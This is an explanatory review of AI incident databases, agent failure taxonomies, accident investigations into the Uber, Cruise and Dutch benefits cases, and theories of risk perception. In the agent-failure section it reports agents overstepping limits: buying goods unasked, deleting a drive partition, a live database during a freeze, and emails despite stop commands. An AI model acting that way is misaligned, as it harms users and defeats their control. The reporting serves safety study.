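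Automatic coding also introduces errors. In *When AI Fails, What's Next?*, Popchanovska, Gjorgjevikj and colleagues (2026) used a language model to extract the reported responses to incidents from news articles. A second model compared 375 of the extracted statements with their sources and judged 87% faithful. Most of the others had dropped a hedge or an attribution, which could make an allegation read as fact. The errors were concentrated in non-English articles. Such omissions would probably do more harm in coding technical causes, because articles often contain only a hedged guess about the cause.

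### Failures of generative AI

Li, Bickersteth and colleagues (2025) coded 499 incidents by hand for *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI*. These were all the cases in AIID and AIAAIC in which they judged a generative system (one that produces text, images, audio or video) to be at fault. Two researchers adapted Raji and colleagues' list of product failures, adding categories for the ways people use AI. They practised on a tenth of the incidents, coded the rest separately and settled every disagreement by discussion. An incident could have several failure modes, so the counts below add up to more than 499.

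| Stage | Incidents | Failure modes |
|---|---|---|
| Design | 112 | Problematic data collection and use 86; poor-quality training data 25; resource demands 3 |
| Development and evaluation | 118 | Hallucination 56; failure to comply with contextual norms 36; lack of robustness against adversarial prompting 19; failure of safety guardrails 13; failure of commonsense reasoning 2 |
| Release | 9 | Unanticipated use 6; lack of transparency about capabilities or limitations 3 |
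| Use | 301 | Malicious use 198; undisclosed or unwelcome use 80; improper use 23; contested use 7 |

Malicious use appears in two-fifths of the incidents. Most of these involve deepfakes, which people used to impersonate executives, run scams, spread political falsehoods or make sexual images of people without their consent. These cases are mostly misuse rather than AI failure. Without them, the largest categories are developers' indiscriminate collection and use of data, the use of AI where others expected human work, and hallucination, in which a system presents a falsehood as fact.

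Most of the incidents harmed people or organisations that had not used the system. All but one of the harms to autonomy, a category made up largely of impersonation, fell on such outsiders. When users or developers were harmed, the most frequent failure mode was hallucination. Li and colleagues conclude that testing what a model can do mainly protects its users. A more accurate model does little, for example, for someone whose face a stranger has put into a pornographic video.

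Some harms required two failures. When lawyers cited non-existent cases in court, a chatbot had invented the cases and the lawyers had not checked them. Li and colleagues code the first failure as hallucination and the second as improper use, and argue that avoiding either one might have prevented the harm.

An earlier study by Velázquez and colleagues found nearly the opposite. It covered 639 incidents involving AI of all kinds and found that most harmed the user and involved no malice. Li and colleagues attribute the contrast to a difference between generative AI and older AI. This is plausible, but Velázquez and colleagues used language models to classify their incidents, which may explain some of the contrast.

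The harm counts also include unclear cases, because the coders assumed the worst when a report didn't establish whether anyone had suffered harm. For example, one chatbot persuaded its user to have a dog put down, and they coded the case as if the decision had been wrong. The rule makes sense for spotting dangers, but some of the recorded harms may not have happened. Li and colleagues later built a survey of the public on the same failure modes.

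### Failures between people and agents

Wang and colleagues searched the same two archives for incidents involving AI agents. Before coding the incidents, they checked more than 400 product names and kept the 98 that met their definition of an agent. They then collected every incident that involved one of those products, was tagged "agentic" in the databases, or had "agent" or "bot" in its title. This left 979 of the 3,754 records, including 29 duplicates.

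The team read the sources for the other 950 and discarded 255, leaving 695 incidents. Of those discarded, 135 did not concern an agent, 52 involved no actual failure or harm, and 68 involved a problem that did not arise between the agent and a person, such as a dispute over training data. Two researchers separately screened the same 50 candidates and agreed well, with a kappa of 0.85.

The team screened 280 of the records the search had passed over and found 23 that belonged in the study. At that rate, the search missed about 230 incidents, or a quarter of those eligible. All 23 fitted the existing categories, so the list of failure modes is probably more complete than the incident counts.

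Two researchers built the list of categories from 200 incidents. They described what had broken down in each one, grouped the descriptions, and revised the groups with their colleagues over more than sixteen rounds. They then coded 139 incidents independently. Their agreement, measured by kappa, ranged from 0.74 for behavioural drift to 0.93 for an unclear agent role, which is high for categories of this kind.

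The researchers also coded each agent's autonomy as low if a person took part in each of its contributions, and high if the agent took the lead and the person only delegated, approved or watched. They coded 453 incidents as low autonomy and 242 as high.

| Stage | Failure mode | Total | Low autonomy | High autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| During interaction | Boundary violation (the agent goes beyond what the user asked or knowingly allowed) | 261 | 170 | 91 |
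| | Unclear provenance (the user cannot tell where information came from) | 224 | 184 | 40 |
| | Unclear agent role | 88 | 63 | 25 |
| | Insufficient control | 81 | 45 | 36 |
| | Limited visibility | 38 | 19 | 19 |
| When something goes wrong | Failure goes undetected | 152 | 114 | 38 |
| | No timely intervention | 60 | 6 | 54 |
| | Intervention or handoff failure | 42 | 25 | 17 |
| | No effective repair | 42 | 22 | 20 |
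| Over time | Accumulated behavioural drift | 56 | 43 | 13 |
| | Unhealthy emotional and cognitive dependency | 54 | 49 | 5 |
| | Overextension of delegated authority | 44 | 16 | 28 |

The definition of an agent is broad enough to include chatbots, smart speakers, image generators and Tesla's Autopilot, which helps explain why most cases are low-autonomy. Boundary violation is also a broad category, since the researchers merged it during revisions with cases in which users could not tell what an agent had access to.

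All twelve modes occur at both levels of autonomy but take different forms at each. In a low-autonomy boundary violation, a student of Asian descent asked an image generator to make her headshot look more professional, and it lightened her skin and gave her blue eyes. The result was offensive, but she could discard it. In a high-autonomy case, a journalist asked OpenAI's Operator to find cheap eggs nearby, and the agent bought a dozen for about $31 on the journalist's card.

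Unclear provenance also becomes harder to deal with. ChatGPT attributed articles to the Guardian that the newspaper had never published, but a suspicious reader could check whether they existed. A lawsuit against GitHub alleges that its Copilot tool reproduces open-source code without attribution. If so, a programmer who accepts a suggestion can't tell whether someone else's licence applies to it, and the finished program contains no record of where the code came from.

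The biggest change from chatbots to agents is in how far a failure can be corrected. Microsoft's Copilot chatbot falsely said that a German journalist had committed crimes he had reported on. The false result could be removed, but it came back three days later. When a user asked Google's Antigravity agent to clear one project's cache, it deleted an entire drive partition with a command that bypasses the recycle bin, and most attempts at recovery failed. Another agent, while testing what it could do in a gym's booking system, removed a stranger from a waiting list and could not restore the stranger's place.

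In the table, "no timely intervention" occurs almost entirely in high-autonomy incidents. In one case of this failure, a coding agent deleted a company's live database and its backups in about nine seconds. Wang and colleagues draw no conclusions from the sizes of the counts, since these reflect what people documented publicly. The high-autonomy incidents are also mostly recent, so the table partly compares old products with new ones. The team built its list from mostly low-autonomy cases, so a sample of mostly autonomous agents might have produced different categories.

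Wang and colleagues' practical argument depends less on the counts. They point out that a rule typed into a prompt is just another instruction for the agent to weigh, which is why Replit's agent could delete a database during a declared freeze. An approval step is stronger, but it may not cover the operation that matters, or people may start approving everything without looking. Users who regained control usually did so from outside the product. Police in Germany entered a flat and unplugged a smart speaker that was playing loud music at two in the morning. A Meta employee sent commands from her phone to stop an agent from deleting her email, but they didn't work, and she had to get to her computer to end the process. By then the agent had deleted more than 200 messages. The team therefore wants products to offer controls between full delegation and switching the agent off.

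### Logs of agents' runs

Wang and colleagues leave out failures that happen entirely among agents. MAST, which Cemri and colleagues published in 2025, covers these. It applies to systems in which several language-model agents share a task, for example with one writing code and another checking it. Cemri and colleagues worked from traces, the step-by-step records of a run, and identified 14 failure modes in three groups:

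- *System design*, which includes an agent needlessly repeating a step.
- *Misalignment between agents*, which includes one agent ignoring what another has told it.
- *Task verification*, which includes a check that passes faulty work.

They also built an automatic annotator, which agreed with human experts 94% of the time, with a kappa of 0.77.

Other teams have since applied the list to newer systems. *Ask Your Advisor* (2026), a study of when an agent should consult a stronger model, classified over 1,600 failed runs. The most common errors were ignoring another agent's input and verifying results incorrectly. The researchers caution that several of the failure modes require agents to communicate. A system whose agents never consult one another will score well on those modes even if it is no better designed.

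Logs also include successful runs, and this can change which failures look important. *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) compared successful and failed runs for three models. With Gemini 3 Flash, incorrect verification appeared in 66% of failed runs and 14% of successful ones. Needless repetition appeared in 71% of failed runs but also in 59% of successful ones, so it may be part of how these systems explore a problem. A researcher with only the failed runs would have ranked repetition above incorrect verification. Incident databases contain only failures, so researchers who use them can easily make the same mistake and will find it hard to detect.

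Both people and language models can miss failures even when the log is complete. *MASIF* (2026) assembled 1,828 traces, over half of them from MAST, and used a language model to look for failures at each step. Two people then audited 45 of the traces and found 21 failures that the model had missed, but only five of these were found by both auditors independently. Many of the difficult cases depended on evidence spread over a long run, or on whether to count a repeated error once or several times.

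Microsoft's AI red team built its 2025 list of agent failures through threat modelling, which means working out in advance how a system could go wrong or be attacked. It grouped the failures by their effect on safe operation. The list has no counts because it does not come from observed cases.

### What the incident records leave out

Journalists choose most of what enters the databases. Li and colleagues suspect that deepfakes are over-reported because they are sensational and easy to understand. Problems that a company finds while building or testing a product are probably under-reported, since the company often has no duty or incentive to publish them. Employees and students who use AI against the rules also have reasons not to report it. Harm that builds up slowly, such as a loss of skill, may never produce an event to report.

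Different editors also find different incidents. Wang and colleagues compared 20 AIAAIC entries and 16 AIID entries with "agent" in the title, and only six of the 30 distinct incidents (20%) appeared in both sets. The comparison is small, and it would miss a shared incident if only one database used "agent" in the title. Still, it suggests that a study based on one archive misses many incidents in the other. Combining the archives would count any shared incidents twice unless someone removed the duplicates.

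Both archives also omit details that an engineer would want, such as how autonomous the agent was, how many actions it took after the last human input, whether there was an approval step, and whether anyone could undo the result. Repairs are also hard to see because, as Popchanovska and colleagues note, lawsuits and public statements get into the news, while retraining, engineering fixes and changes to monitoring mostly stay in internal documents.

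The most serious gap in these records is still the total number of uses. Wang and colleagues found 42 cases in which an attempt to stop an agent or hand over to a human failed, but there could have been a thousand such attempts or a hundred million. A rise in the count would not show that agents were becoming less safe, since more people might be using them. The OECD divides its incidents by the total amount of AI news and finds that the share has fallen, but it could fall because journalists are writing more about AI companies' finances.

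Run logs include successful runs as well as failed ones, so they can be used to calculate a failure rate. In one set of web-search tasks in *MASIF*, 609 of 680 runs failed, or about 90%. That rate applies only to one system answering test questions, and nobody was depending on the answers. Companies rarely publish their logs of ordinary use, which could give the failure rates that matter most.

### What mandatory reporting would change

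Pittaras and McGregor point out that aviation has long had mandatory incident reports that include an analysis of what happened. A similar requirement for AI would capture failures that companies now fix in private. It could also require the missing details, including the agent's permissions, the sequence of its actions and the last point at which a person could have intervened. Annotators would then have to guess fewer causes.

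*An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting*, from Georgetown University's research centre CSET, recommends combining mandatory, voluntary and citizen reports. This makes sense because companies can report only the incidents they know about, and the victim of a deepfake may be the only person who knows what happened. The paper also recommends a standard classification and an investigative safety board. Even strict mandatory reporting would not produce failure rates unless companies also had to disclose how much people use their systems, for example in miles driven or tasks completed.

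In 2026, legal duties to report AI incidents cover only some systems in some places. Article 73 of the European Union's AI Act covers serious incidents involving systems it classes as high-risk. A California law in force since January 2026 requires developers of the most powerful models to report critical safety incidents to the state. The US federal road-safety regulator ordered manufacturers and operators in 2021 to report certain crashes involving automated driving. Many of the incidents in AIID and AIAAIC, such as invented newspaper articles and unwanted grocery orders, would probably fall outside all three.

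## What accident investigations add

Incident databases seldom show why a failure happened, but investigators with access to a company's logs, staff and internal messages can often find out. They have done so for a fatal crash in Arizona, a robotaxi accident in San Francisco and a benefits scandal in the Netherlands. In each case, sensing or modelling errors, design choices, human supervision and the organisation's conduct played some part. The investigators stressed different factors depending partly on who had appointed them and what they had been asked to find out.

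### The Uber test car in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, a test car run by Uber's self-driving division killed Elaine Herzberg, 49, as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was a Volvo that Uber had fitted with its own driving software, and an employee sat at the wheel to take over in an emergency. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents but does not assign legal blame, published *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) twenty months later. The board had the software's own log, so it could reconstruct the last seconds in detail:

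| Seconds before impact | Software's classification of Herzberg | Prediction or action |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | Not on the car's path |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Standing still |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Standing still, then moving along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternately vehicle and unknown object | Alternately standing still and moving along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Standing still, then moving along the next lane |
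| 1.5 | Unknown object | Standing still, partly in the car's lane; plan to steer around |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path; emergency; one-second wait begins |
| 0.2 | Bicycle | Alarm sounds; plan to slow down gradually |
| 0.02 | Bicycle | Operator takes the wheel |

The sensors detected Herzberg from about 350 feet away, and the system reported no faults. The error was in classification and prediction. Each time the software reclassified her, it discarded her previous positions and treated her as a new object with no history of movement. Uber had also not designed the system to expect pedestrians to cross outside a crosswalk.

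Some of Uber's design choices then removed the remaining protection. When the software detected an emergency, it delayed braking for one second without alerting the operator, because Uber feared that false alarms would make the car brake hard for no reason. If the braking it was allowed to use could no longer prevent a collision after that second, the software sounded an alarm and slowed the car gently, rather than braking hard to reduce the impact. Uber had also switched off Volvo's automatic braking whenever its own software was driving, because the two radar systems could interfere with each other and the brakes could not rank competing commands. Volvo later simulated 20 versions of Herzberg's walk. Its system avoided her in 17 and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. Volvo was testing its own product and assumed ideal sensors, but a British research centre's track test also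 found that the standard car either avoided a dummy or slowed substantially.

The one-second wait probably mattered less than it appears to, and less than the four seconds of wrong predictions before it. Uber let braking increase by no more than 5 metres per second squared each second, so the car needed 1.4 seconds to reach its maximum permitted braking of 7 metres per second squared. By a rough calculation, a car that began braking within those limits 1.2 seconds before impact would still have hit Herzberg at 30 to 35 mph, compared with the actual 39.

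The operator was streaming a television show on her phone. She looked down for 34% of the time the car was moving on public roads, including 23 times in the last three minutes, and looked up about a second before impact. The NTSB calculated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to react, probably enough to avoid the crash or make it less severe. She had completed the same route 73 times with the software driving. The board described her distraction as a typical effect of automation complacency, the tendency to watch a system less carefully the more reliably it works.

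Uber's self-driving division had no dedicated safety manager or formal safety plan. It had installed cameras facing its operators, but supervisors rarely looked at the recordings. About five months before the crash, it had reduced the number of operators per car from two to one.

The NTSB gave the operator's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause. It listed as contributing factors Uber's poor risk assessment, oversight and safety culture, Arizona's weak supervision of testing, and the crossing by a pedestrian with a high level of methamphetamine in her blood. The board's chairman, Robert Sumwalt, instead emphasised Uber's role, calling the collision "the last link of a long chain of actions and decisions" by an organisation that had not made safety its top priority (Insurance Journal, 2019).

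### The Cruise robotaxi in San Francisco

On 2 October 2023, a human driver in a Nissan hit a woman crossing a San Francisco street against the signal. The impact threw her in front of a driverless taxi run by Cruise, which General Motors (GM) mostly owned. The taxi ran over her, stopped briefly, then drove on with her underneath. Cruise hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to examine its dealings with regulators, and the engineering consultancy Exponent to establish the technical cause. Cruise (2024) filed both reports with the California Public Utilities Commission.

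Exponent found that the taxi had tracked both the woman and the Nissan correctly, and that the paths it predicted for them were consistent with a collision. But the software checked only whether either would enter the taxi's path, not what might happen if they hit each other. The woman landed in the taxi's lane 0.78 seconds before it reached her, which was also the last moment when braking could have prevented contact. The taxi began braking 0.25 seconds before impact and hit her at 18.6 mph. Exponent judged that a reasonable human driver would probably have hit her too.

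But an alert human driver would not have driven on. The sensors that the software used to locate the impact detected only the woman's raised leg, bent out towards the next lane, so the software registered a side collision. Cruise had designed the car to make an emergency stop after a frontal collision like this one, but to pull over to the outermost lane after a less serious one. The taxi was already in that lane, but Cruise's map had the lane's edge wrong, so the taxi moved off. It dragged the woman about 20 feet, reaching 7.7 mph, with her lower legs in view of one of its cameras the whole time. It stopped only because one wheel was turning at a different rate from the others, which the software treated as a fault.

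Misreading the impact was a sensing error, but the rule the car then applied was a design choice that let it move off without first locating the person it had hit. Human supervisors could do little by then, because nobody was on board and the car had stopped again within nine seconds of the impact. According to Cruise's interview notes, one remote assistant in Arizona could "see and hear the bumps" and another saw the taxi pulling over. Quinn Emanuel was unable to interview either of them.

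Quinn Emanuel criticised what Cruise did next. More than 100 employees had learned of the dragging before the company met officials on 3 October. Cruise's representatives planned to play a 45-second video and let it "speak for itself", and in most meetings they did not mention the dragging aloud. In three of the meetings, a poor internet connection probably kept officials from seeing the video clearly. California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's driverless permit three weeks later. The lawyers blamed poor leadership, an "us versus them" attitude towards regulators and a fixation on proving that the Nissan had caused the accident. They did not find that anyone had set out to deceive. Cruise later recalled and updated its software, and its chief executive and several other senior staff left.

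Both reports have limits that the NTSB's does not. Quinn Emanuel worked for Cruise and GM and interviewed 88 current and former Cruise employees and contractors but none of the regulators. Stanford CIS (2024) points out that Exponent is known for working with defendants and that the public version of its analysis is heavily redacted. More importantly, both firms excluded Cruise's wider safety processes from their work, and neither asked why nobody had caught the pull-over rule before the accident. The NTSB had made that kind of question central in Tempe.

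### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

The Dutch tax authority pays parents an allowance towards the cost of childcare. From 2013 it used a risk-scoring model to help choose which applications its staff should examine more closely. Over several years the authority wrongly accused thousands of parents of fraud and demanded repayments, often of tens of thousands of euros, and some parents lost their homes.

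The Dutch Data Protection Authority reported in 2020 that the model had used whether an applicant held Dutch nationality as one of its risk indicators. It found this unlawful and discriminatory, and in 2021 it fined the tax authority €2.75 million for this and other uses of nationality data. People had chosen to include nationality, so the harm can be explained without a malfunction. A high score did not by itself stop anyone's allowance, because an official then reviewed the file. But Amnesty International found in *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) that the official had no information about why the model had scored the application as high-risk, and so had little basis for an independent check.

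*Ongekend onrecht* ("Unprecedented injustice"), the parliamentary committee report published in December 2020, stressed law and administration far more than the model. Under an all-or-nothing reading of the rules, parents who could not document a small part of their costs had to repay the whole year's allowance. The administrative courts upheld this reading until 2019. The committee concluded that the state had violated basic principles of the rule of law, and criticised ministers, parliament and the courts as well as the tax authority. The government resigned in January 2021. Many families also came under suspicion through investigations of childminding agencies rather than through a risk score, so removing the model would not have prevented the scandal.

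### What investigators find that databases miss

A database built on press reports repeats the press's mistakes, at least for a time. The day after the San Francisco accident, Cruise's communications staff continued to tell journalists that the taxi had stopped immediately after hitting the woman, even though senior members of the team knew by then that it had moved again. CNBC and ABC News published the statement. An annotator working from those articles would have recorded a collision that the taxi could hardly have avoided and missed the dragging, which was the more serious failure. The first press report of the dragging appeared on 6 October. Investigators can also use logs to correct witness accounts. The Uber operator told investigators she had been using the car's tablet just before the crash, but the tablet's records showed no interaction.

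Investigators can also find earlier warning signs that harmed nobody. Uber's test cars had been in 37 other crashes and incidents while driving themselves in the 18 months before the crash, and according to IEEE Spectrum's *NTSB Investigation Into Deadly Uber Self-Driving Car Crash Reveals Lax Attitude*, Arizona officials told investigators they had collected no safety information from developers. Another vehicle hit Uber's in 33 of the 37 cases, which makes the total less alarming. Uber's experience with its operators provided more telling warnings. In the year before the crash, Uber had reviewed some of its camera footage and caught 18 operators breaking its phone rule. Operators also routinely encountered pedestrians crossing outside crosswalks. Uber trained them for this but did not design its software to expect it.

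Outsiders can rarely tell that a safeguard has been switched off, because press reports describe what happened and not what could have prevented it. Uber had a reason for each safeguard it removed. Volvo's braking system could interfere with Uber's radar, a false alarm could trigger hard braking, and a new tablet had made the second operator's job easier. Each decision may have looked tolerable while the other protections were still in place, but together they left Herzberg's safety dependent on one person's attention, much as one would expect from normal accident theory.

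Interviews and internal messages can reveal incentives as well. Uber told the NTSB that using one operator per car allowed it to run more test cars. Cruise was trying to expand, and on the night of its accident one executive wrote that the company was "under siege". The next day, safety and engineering staff asked whether to ground the fleet until they had a fix. The chief executive and the chief operating officer decided against it, and the chief executive reportedly called the accident an "edge case".

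### A comparison of 60 accident reports

Comparing accident reports is one way to look for patterns that a single case cannot show. In *Risk Perception in Complex Systems*, Wen, Sajid and Arunthavanathan (2025) compared 30 US Chemical Safety Board reports on process control, the automation that runs chemical plants and similar facilities, with 30 National Transportation Safety Board reports on vehicles with some degree of automation. None of the process control cases involved AI, but Wen and colleagues included them to anticipate what might go wrong when plants adopt it.

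In process control, most triggers came from inside the system, such as worn equipment, drifting instruments or reactive chemicals. In the vehicle cases, most came from outside. Pedestrians or cyclists were the trigger in ten cases and the unpredictable behaviour of other vehicles in seven, while the system's misreading of its surroundings was the trigger in five. This makes sense because a plant, unlike a road, is a closed environment. But what counts as the trigger depends on where the coder starts the sequence of events, so the Tempe crash could be classed as a pedestrian case or as a misreading by the software.

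Wen and colleagues also gave each accident one main type of failure:

| Failure type | Process control | Vehicles |
|---|---|---|
| Human error | 26.7% | 20.0% |
| Over-reliance on automation | 20.0% | 30.0% |
| Passive monitoring | 16.7% | 36.7% |
| Mode confusion (misunderstanding what the automation is doing) | 13.3% | 10.0% |
| Maintenance or inspection | 23.3% | 3.3% |

They add up the first four rows and conclude that people contributed to 76.7% of the process control failures and 96.7% of the vehicle failures. The scheme makes this result almost unavoidable because it has no category for faulty software or bad design decisions. Even the five cases that began with a sensing error had to go into one of these rows. The Tempe crash would presumably count as passive monitoring, and the totals would not show that the software repeatedly discarded Herzberg's earlier positions.

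Human intervention fully succeeded in only two of the process control cases and four of the vehicle cases. This finding needs similar caution, because when someone prevents an accident, there is usually no accident report to include.

It is also unclear how the cases were selected. Wen and colleagues describe the process control reports as the 30 most recent, but they say they drew a stratified random sample, and they do not list the cases. A language model extracted the data, the first author processed it, and the two co-authors checked the results without coding the reports independently. The contrast in triggers is large enough that some coding errors would not erase it, but the exact percentages may be inaccurate.

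### Why one case cannot give a rate

Investigators choose accidents because they are serious or new, so their reports, like incident databases, can't provide a failure rate. Even when the amount of use is known, a single accident gives only a very rough estimate of the rate. According to Cruise, the San Francisco accident was the first pedestrian injury involving one of its cars in more than five million miles. If such injuries occur at random at a constant rate, one in five million miles is consistent, at the 95% confidence level, with a true rate anywhere from about one per 200 million miles to one per 900,000 miles.

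An investigation can still reveal a good deal about other copies of the same system. The rest of Uber's Volvos ran the same software as the car that killed Herzberg, so they would all have discarded an object's history whenever they reclassified it. The NTSB could establish that the whole fleet had the defect without knowing how often it would cause a crash.

### Hindsight and the last human in the chain

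Hindsight can bias investigators too. In *Hindsight ≠ Foresight* (1975), the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff found that people who knew how an event had turned out rated that outcome as more likely than people who didn't, and were largely unaware that knowing it had influenced them. The NTSB's vice chairman, Bruce Landsberg, wrote of the Tempe crash that the sequence of events was "predictable except for the exact time and place". Nobody at Uber seems to have predicted it, although the company's cars had travelled that route about 50,000 times before the crash.

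Landsberg's claim holds up fairly well if it is judged by what people knew, or could easily have found out, before the accident. Uber knew that pedestrians crossed away from crosswalks and that some operators used their phones, and decades of research had shown that people are poor at monitoring reliable automation. It is much harder to argue that Cruise should have foreseen a raised leg and a mislabelled lane edge in the same accident. But its engineers could have asked in advance what the car would do if it misjudged where it had hit someone.

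Hindsight can also make a repair look more effective than it is. Uber simulated the Tempe crash with revised software, and the car braked more than four seconds before the original moment of impact. The developers knew exactly which crash the new version had to avoid, so the result shows that they had fixed this failure but is little evidence that the software would prevent a different one.

Investigators, companies and officials also tend to blame the last person who could have acted differently. Cruise was right that the Nissan's driver had caused the first collision, but its focus on that driver led it to omit what its own car did afterwards. In the Netherlands, the parents were in that position, and the tax authority treated their paperwork errors as evidence of fraud.

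Visual Expert, a site on human factors, raises the same objection to the NTSB's finding on Tempe. It calls the board's conclusions "highly surprising" because the board accepted that people monitor automation badly, then named one person's failure to monitor it as the probable cause. The board had some grounds for its choice. The operator was watching television against a rule she knew, which goes well beyond a lapse of attention, and an attentive driver could probably have avoided the crash. But an event can have several necessary causes, and calling one "probable" and the others "contributing" is partly a matter of convention. Sumwalt himself, as quoted in IndustryWeek's *Uber Self-Driving Car Unit's Safety Culture Slammed by NTSB* (2019), called the actions of both the software and the operator "symptoms of a deeper problem". The board's six recommendations fit his view better than its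 statement of probable cause does. It addressed them to the federal road-safety regulator, the state of Arizona, an association of motor-vehicle officials and Uber, and did not recommend that operators pay more attention.

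## Theories of how people judge technological risk

Most people with a view on driverless cars or chatbots have never read an accident investigation or looked up an incident count. Researchers who study perceived risk try to find out what people base their judgements on instead. The main theories date from the 1970s and 1980s and need some adapting to apply to AI.

### Dread and unfamiliarity

The psychometric paradigm starts from people's ratings of different risks. In 1978 Fischhoff and colleagues gave 76 people from the League of Women Voters, an American civic organisation, a list of 30 activities and technologies that included swimming, handguns and nuclear power. One group judged how risky each item was, and another judged how beneficial it was. Everyone then rated every item on nine qualities, such as how voluntarily people take the risk and whether it kills one person at a time or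 many at once.

Many of these ratings rise and fall together. When people consider a risk new, for example, they usually also think science understands it poorly. Factor analysis, a statistical technique for finding a few dimensions behind many overlapping measures, reduced the nine qualities to two factors. *Dread* covers risks that feel frightening, uncontrollable, catastrophic and fatal. *Unfamiliarity*, or "unknown risk", covers risks that are new, delayed, hard to observe and poorly understood. Later work, including Paul Slovic's *Perception of risk* (1987), made these labels standard.

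In *What makes risk acceptable?*, Fox-Glassman and Weber (2016) repeated the study with 75 Americans recruited online in 2013. Their figures show how the method places nuclear power and cars on a map. Each rating runs from 1 to 7, and the weights show how closely a quality is associated with each dimension.

| Quality at the top of the scale | Nuclear power | Motor vehicles | Average of 30 items | Weight for dread | Weight for unfamiliarity |
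|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Involuntary | 5.08 | 3.04 | 2.85 | 0.65 | 0.64 |
| Delayed | 4.39 | 2.23 | 3.59 | −0.18 | 0.83 |
| Unknown to those exposed | 3.59 | 2.14 | 2.99 | 0.03 | 0.98 |
| Unknown to science | 2.47 | 2.15 | 2.40 | −0.10 | 0.85 |
| Controllable | 2.19 | 4.41 | 4.32 | −0.88 | −0.34 |
| Old | 3.73 | 5.70 | 5.33 | −0.31 | −0.88 |
| Catastrophic | 5.97 | 4.10 | 3.19 | 0.85 | −0.18 |
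| Dreaded | 5.28 | 2.56 | 2.84 | 0.90 | −0.20 |
| Certain to be fatal | 5.71 | 4.68 | 4.16 | 0.67 | −0.70 |

Nuclear power, for example, has a rating of 5.28 for "dreaded". The standard deviation (a measure of typical spread) of the 30 items on this quality is 0.92, so nuclear power is 2.65 standard deviations above the average. Multiplying 2.65 by the quality's weight of 0.90 gives 2.39. Repeating these steps for the other eight qualities brings the total to 9.64, and dividing that by 3.3, the sum of the squared weights, gives a dread score of 2.9. The same method gives nuclear power an unfamiliarity score of 0.8. Motor vehicles score 0.3 for dread and −0.7 for unfamiliarity.

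Nuclear power rates far above the middle for dread and a little above it for unfamiliarity. Cars rate close to the middle for dread and below it for unfamiliarity. In 1978 nuclear power stood apart from the other items on both dimensions. By 2013 it had fallen to tenth of the 30 items for unfamiliarity, while its dread rating remained extreme.

### What the two dimensions predict

The number of deaths a technology causes only partly predicts how risky the public thinks it is. *Rating the Risks*, an early study that also included students and experts, compared perceived risk with estimates of annual deaths for 25 of the 30 items. Experts' ratings followed the death estimates closely, while the public's followed them only moderately. Ratings of dread and lethality, together with people's own guesses at deaths in a normal and a disastrous year, predicted the League members' and students' risk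 ratings almost perfectly.

Those guesses help explain nuclear power's position. Almost 40% of respondents expected more than 10,000 deaths in a disastrous year. The Reactor Safety Study, an official American assessment, had put the worst credible accident at 3,300 deaths, counting only prompt deaths. Some respondents may have been thinking of later cancers as well.

The evidence on unfamiliarity is more mixed. In Fox-Glassman and Weber's data, the two dimensions together account for 60% of the variation in average perceived risk, but more unfamiliar items had *lower* perceived risk. Familiar items such as handguns and smoking ranked near the top. Newness was associated with higher perceived risk when the other qualities were held constant, so the popular claim that people fear what is new is only partly right.

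The link between perceived risk and demand for regulation is weaker still. Participants in both studies read that an unacceptable risk calls for serious action, such as legislation, and then judged how many times safer each item would have to be to become acceptable. In 1978, their answers correlated with perceived risk at 0.66 and 0.75 in the two groups, but in 2013 there was no significant correlation. The participants who had judged risks wanted cars to be about eight times safer and nuclear power two and a half times safer. They rated handguns the riskiest item but, on average, considered their current level of risk acceptable.

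The theory predicts that the perceived risk of AI will depend on how it is used. Spelling correction software should sit near home appliances on the map, and an AI system that controls a power grid should sit much nearer to nuclear power. Daily use should make AI more familiar but not necessarily less dreaded. Evidence would count against the theory if it showed that perceived risk across many AI uses simply followed the number of people hurt, or that people rated two uses with nearly the same profile very differently.

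### Liking, risk and benefit

Alhakami and Slovic (1994), in *A psychological study of the inverse relationship*, found that people tend to judge a technology they consider risky as low in benefit, and that both judgements are linked to whether they like it overall. Actual risk and benefit, however, ought to go together to some extent, since few societies tolerate things that are both dangerous and useless.

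The proposed explanation is the *affect heuristic*, in which people judge both risk and benefit from a general good or bad feeling about the technology instead of working out each separately. Another possibility is that people carefully subtract benefit from risk and report the net result whether they are asked about risk or benefit.

Finucane, Alhakami and colleagues (2000), in *The Affect Heuristic in Judgments of Risks and Benefits*, used time pressure to test whether people rely on careful subtraction or on a feeling, which is faster. They asked 54 Australian students to rate 23 items for risk and benefit, and gave about half of them only 5.2 seconds per rating. The correlation between the two ratings, calculated across students for each item, averaged −0.12 without time pressure and −0.37 with it. For alcoholic drinks, it went from 0.07 to −0.71. This supports the affect heuristic, but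 the average correlation without time pressure was close to zero, so the heuristic may describe snap judgements better than considered ones.

In a second experiment, 213 American students read short texts about either the risks or the benefits of three technologies. After students read a paragraph on nuclear power's good safety record, their average rating of its risk fell from 7.48 to 6.61 on a ten-point scale. Their average rating of its benefit rose from 5.25 to 6.02, although the paragraph did not mention benefits. But only half of the attempts to change a rating moved it in the intended direction. When they did, the other rating moved as predicted 45% of the time and contrary to the prediction 23% of the time.

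*Risky Therefore Not Beneficial* (2021) repeated this experiment in two larger studies and again found a strong negative relation between perceived risk and benefit. Three of the four effects appeared again, but telling people that a technology had few benefits did not make them think it riskier. The relation could also depend on a passing mood unrelated to the technology.

If the heuristic applies to AI, an advertisement about how much time a chatbot saves should make the chatbot seem safer, even if the advertisement contains no information about safety. A large experiment in which perceived benefit rose but perceived risk did not change would be evidence against this.

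### What averages hide

The psychometric map describes average ratings, which can make people look more consistent than they are. Averaging many people's ratings before correlating them cancels out individual differences and usually strengthens the correlation. Among students under time pressure in Finucane and colleagues' study, the correlation between average risk and average benefit across 21 items was −0.69, or 48% shared variance. When the researchers calculated the correlation separately for each student, the mean was −0.45, or about 20% shared variance.

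Fox-Glassman and Weber acknowledge this drawback. Their participants agreed only modestly on which items people dread, scoring 0.28 on a measure where 1 means identical rankings. Their sample was also small. In a review of a plan for another replication, Fox-Glassman named low statistical power and long tasks as weaknesses of the earlier studies.

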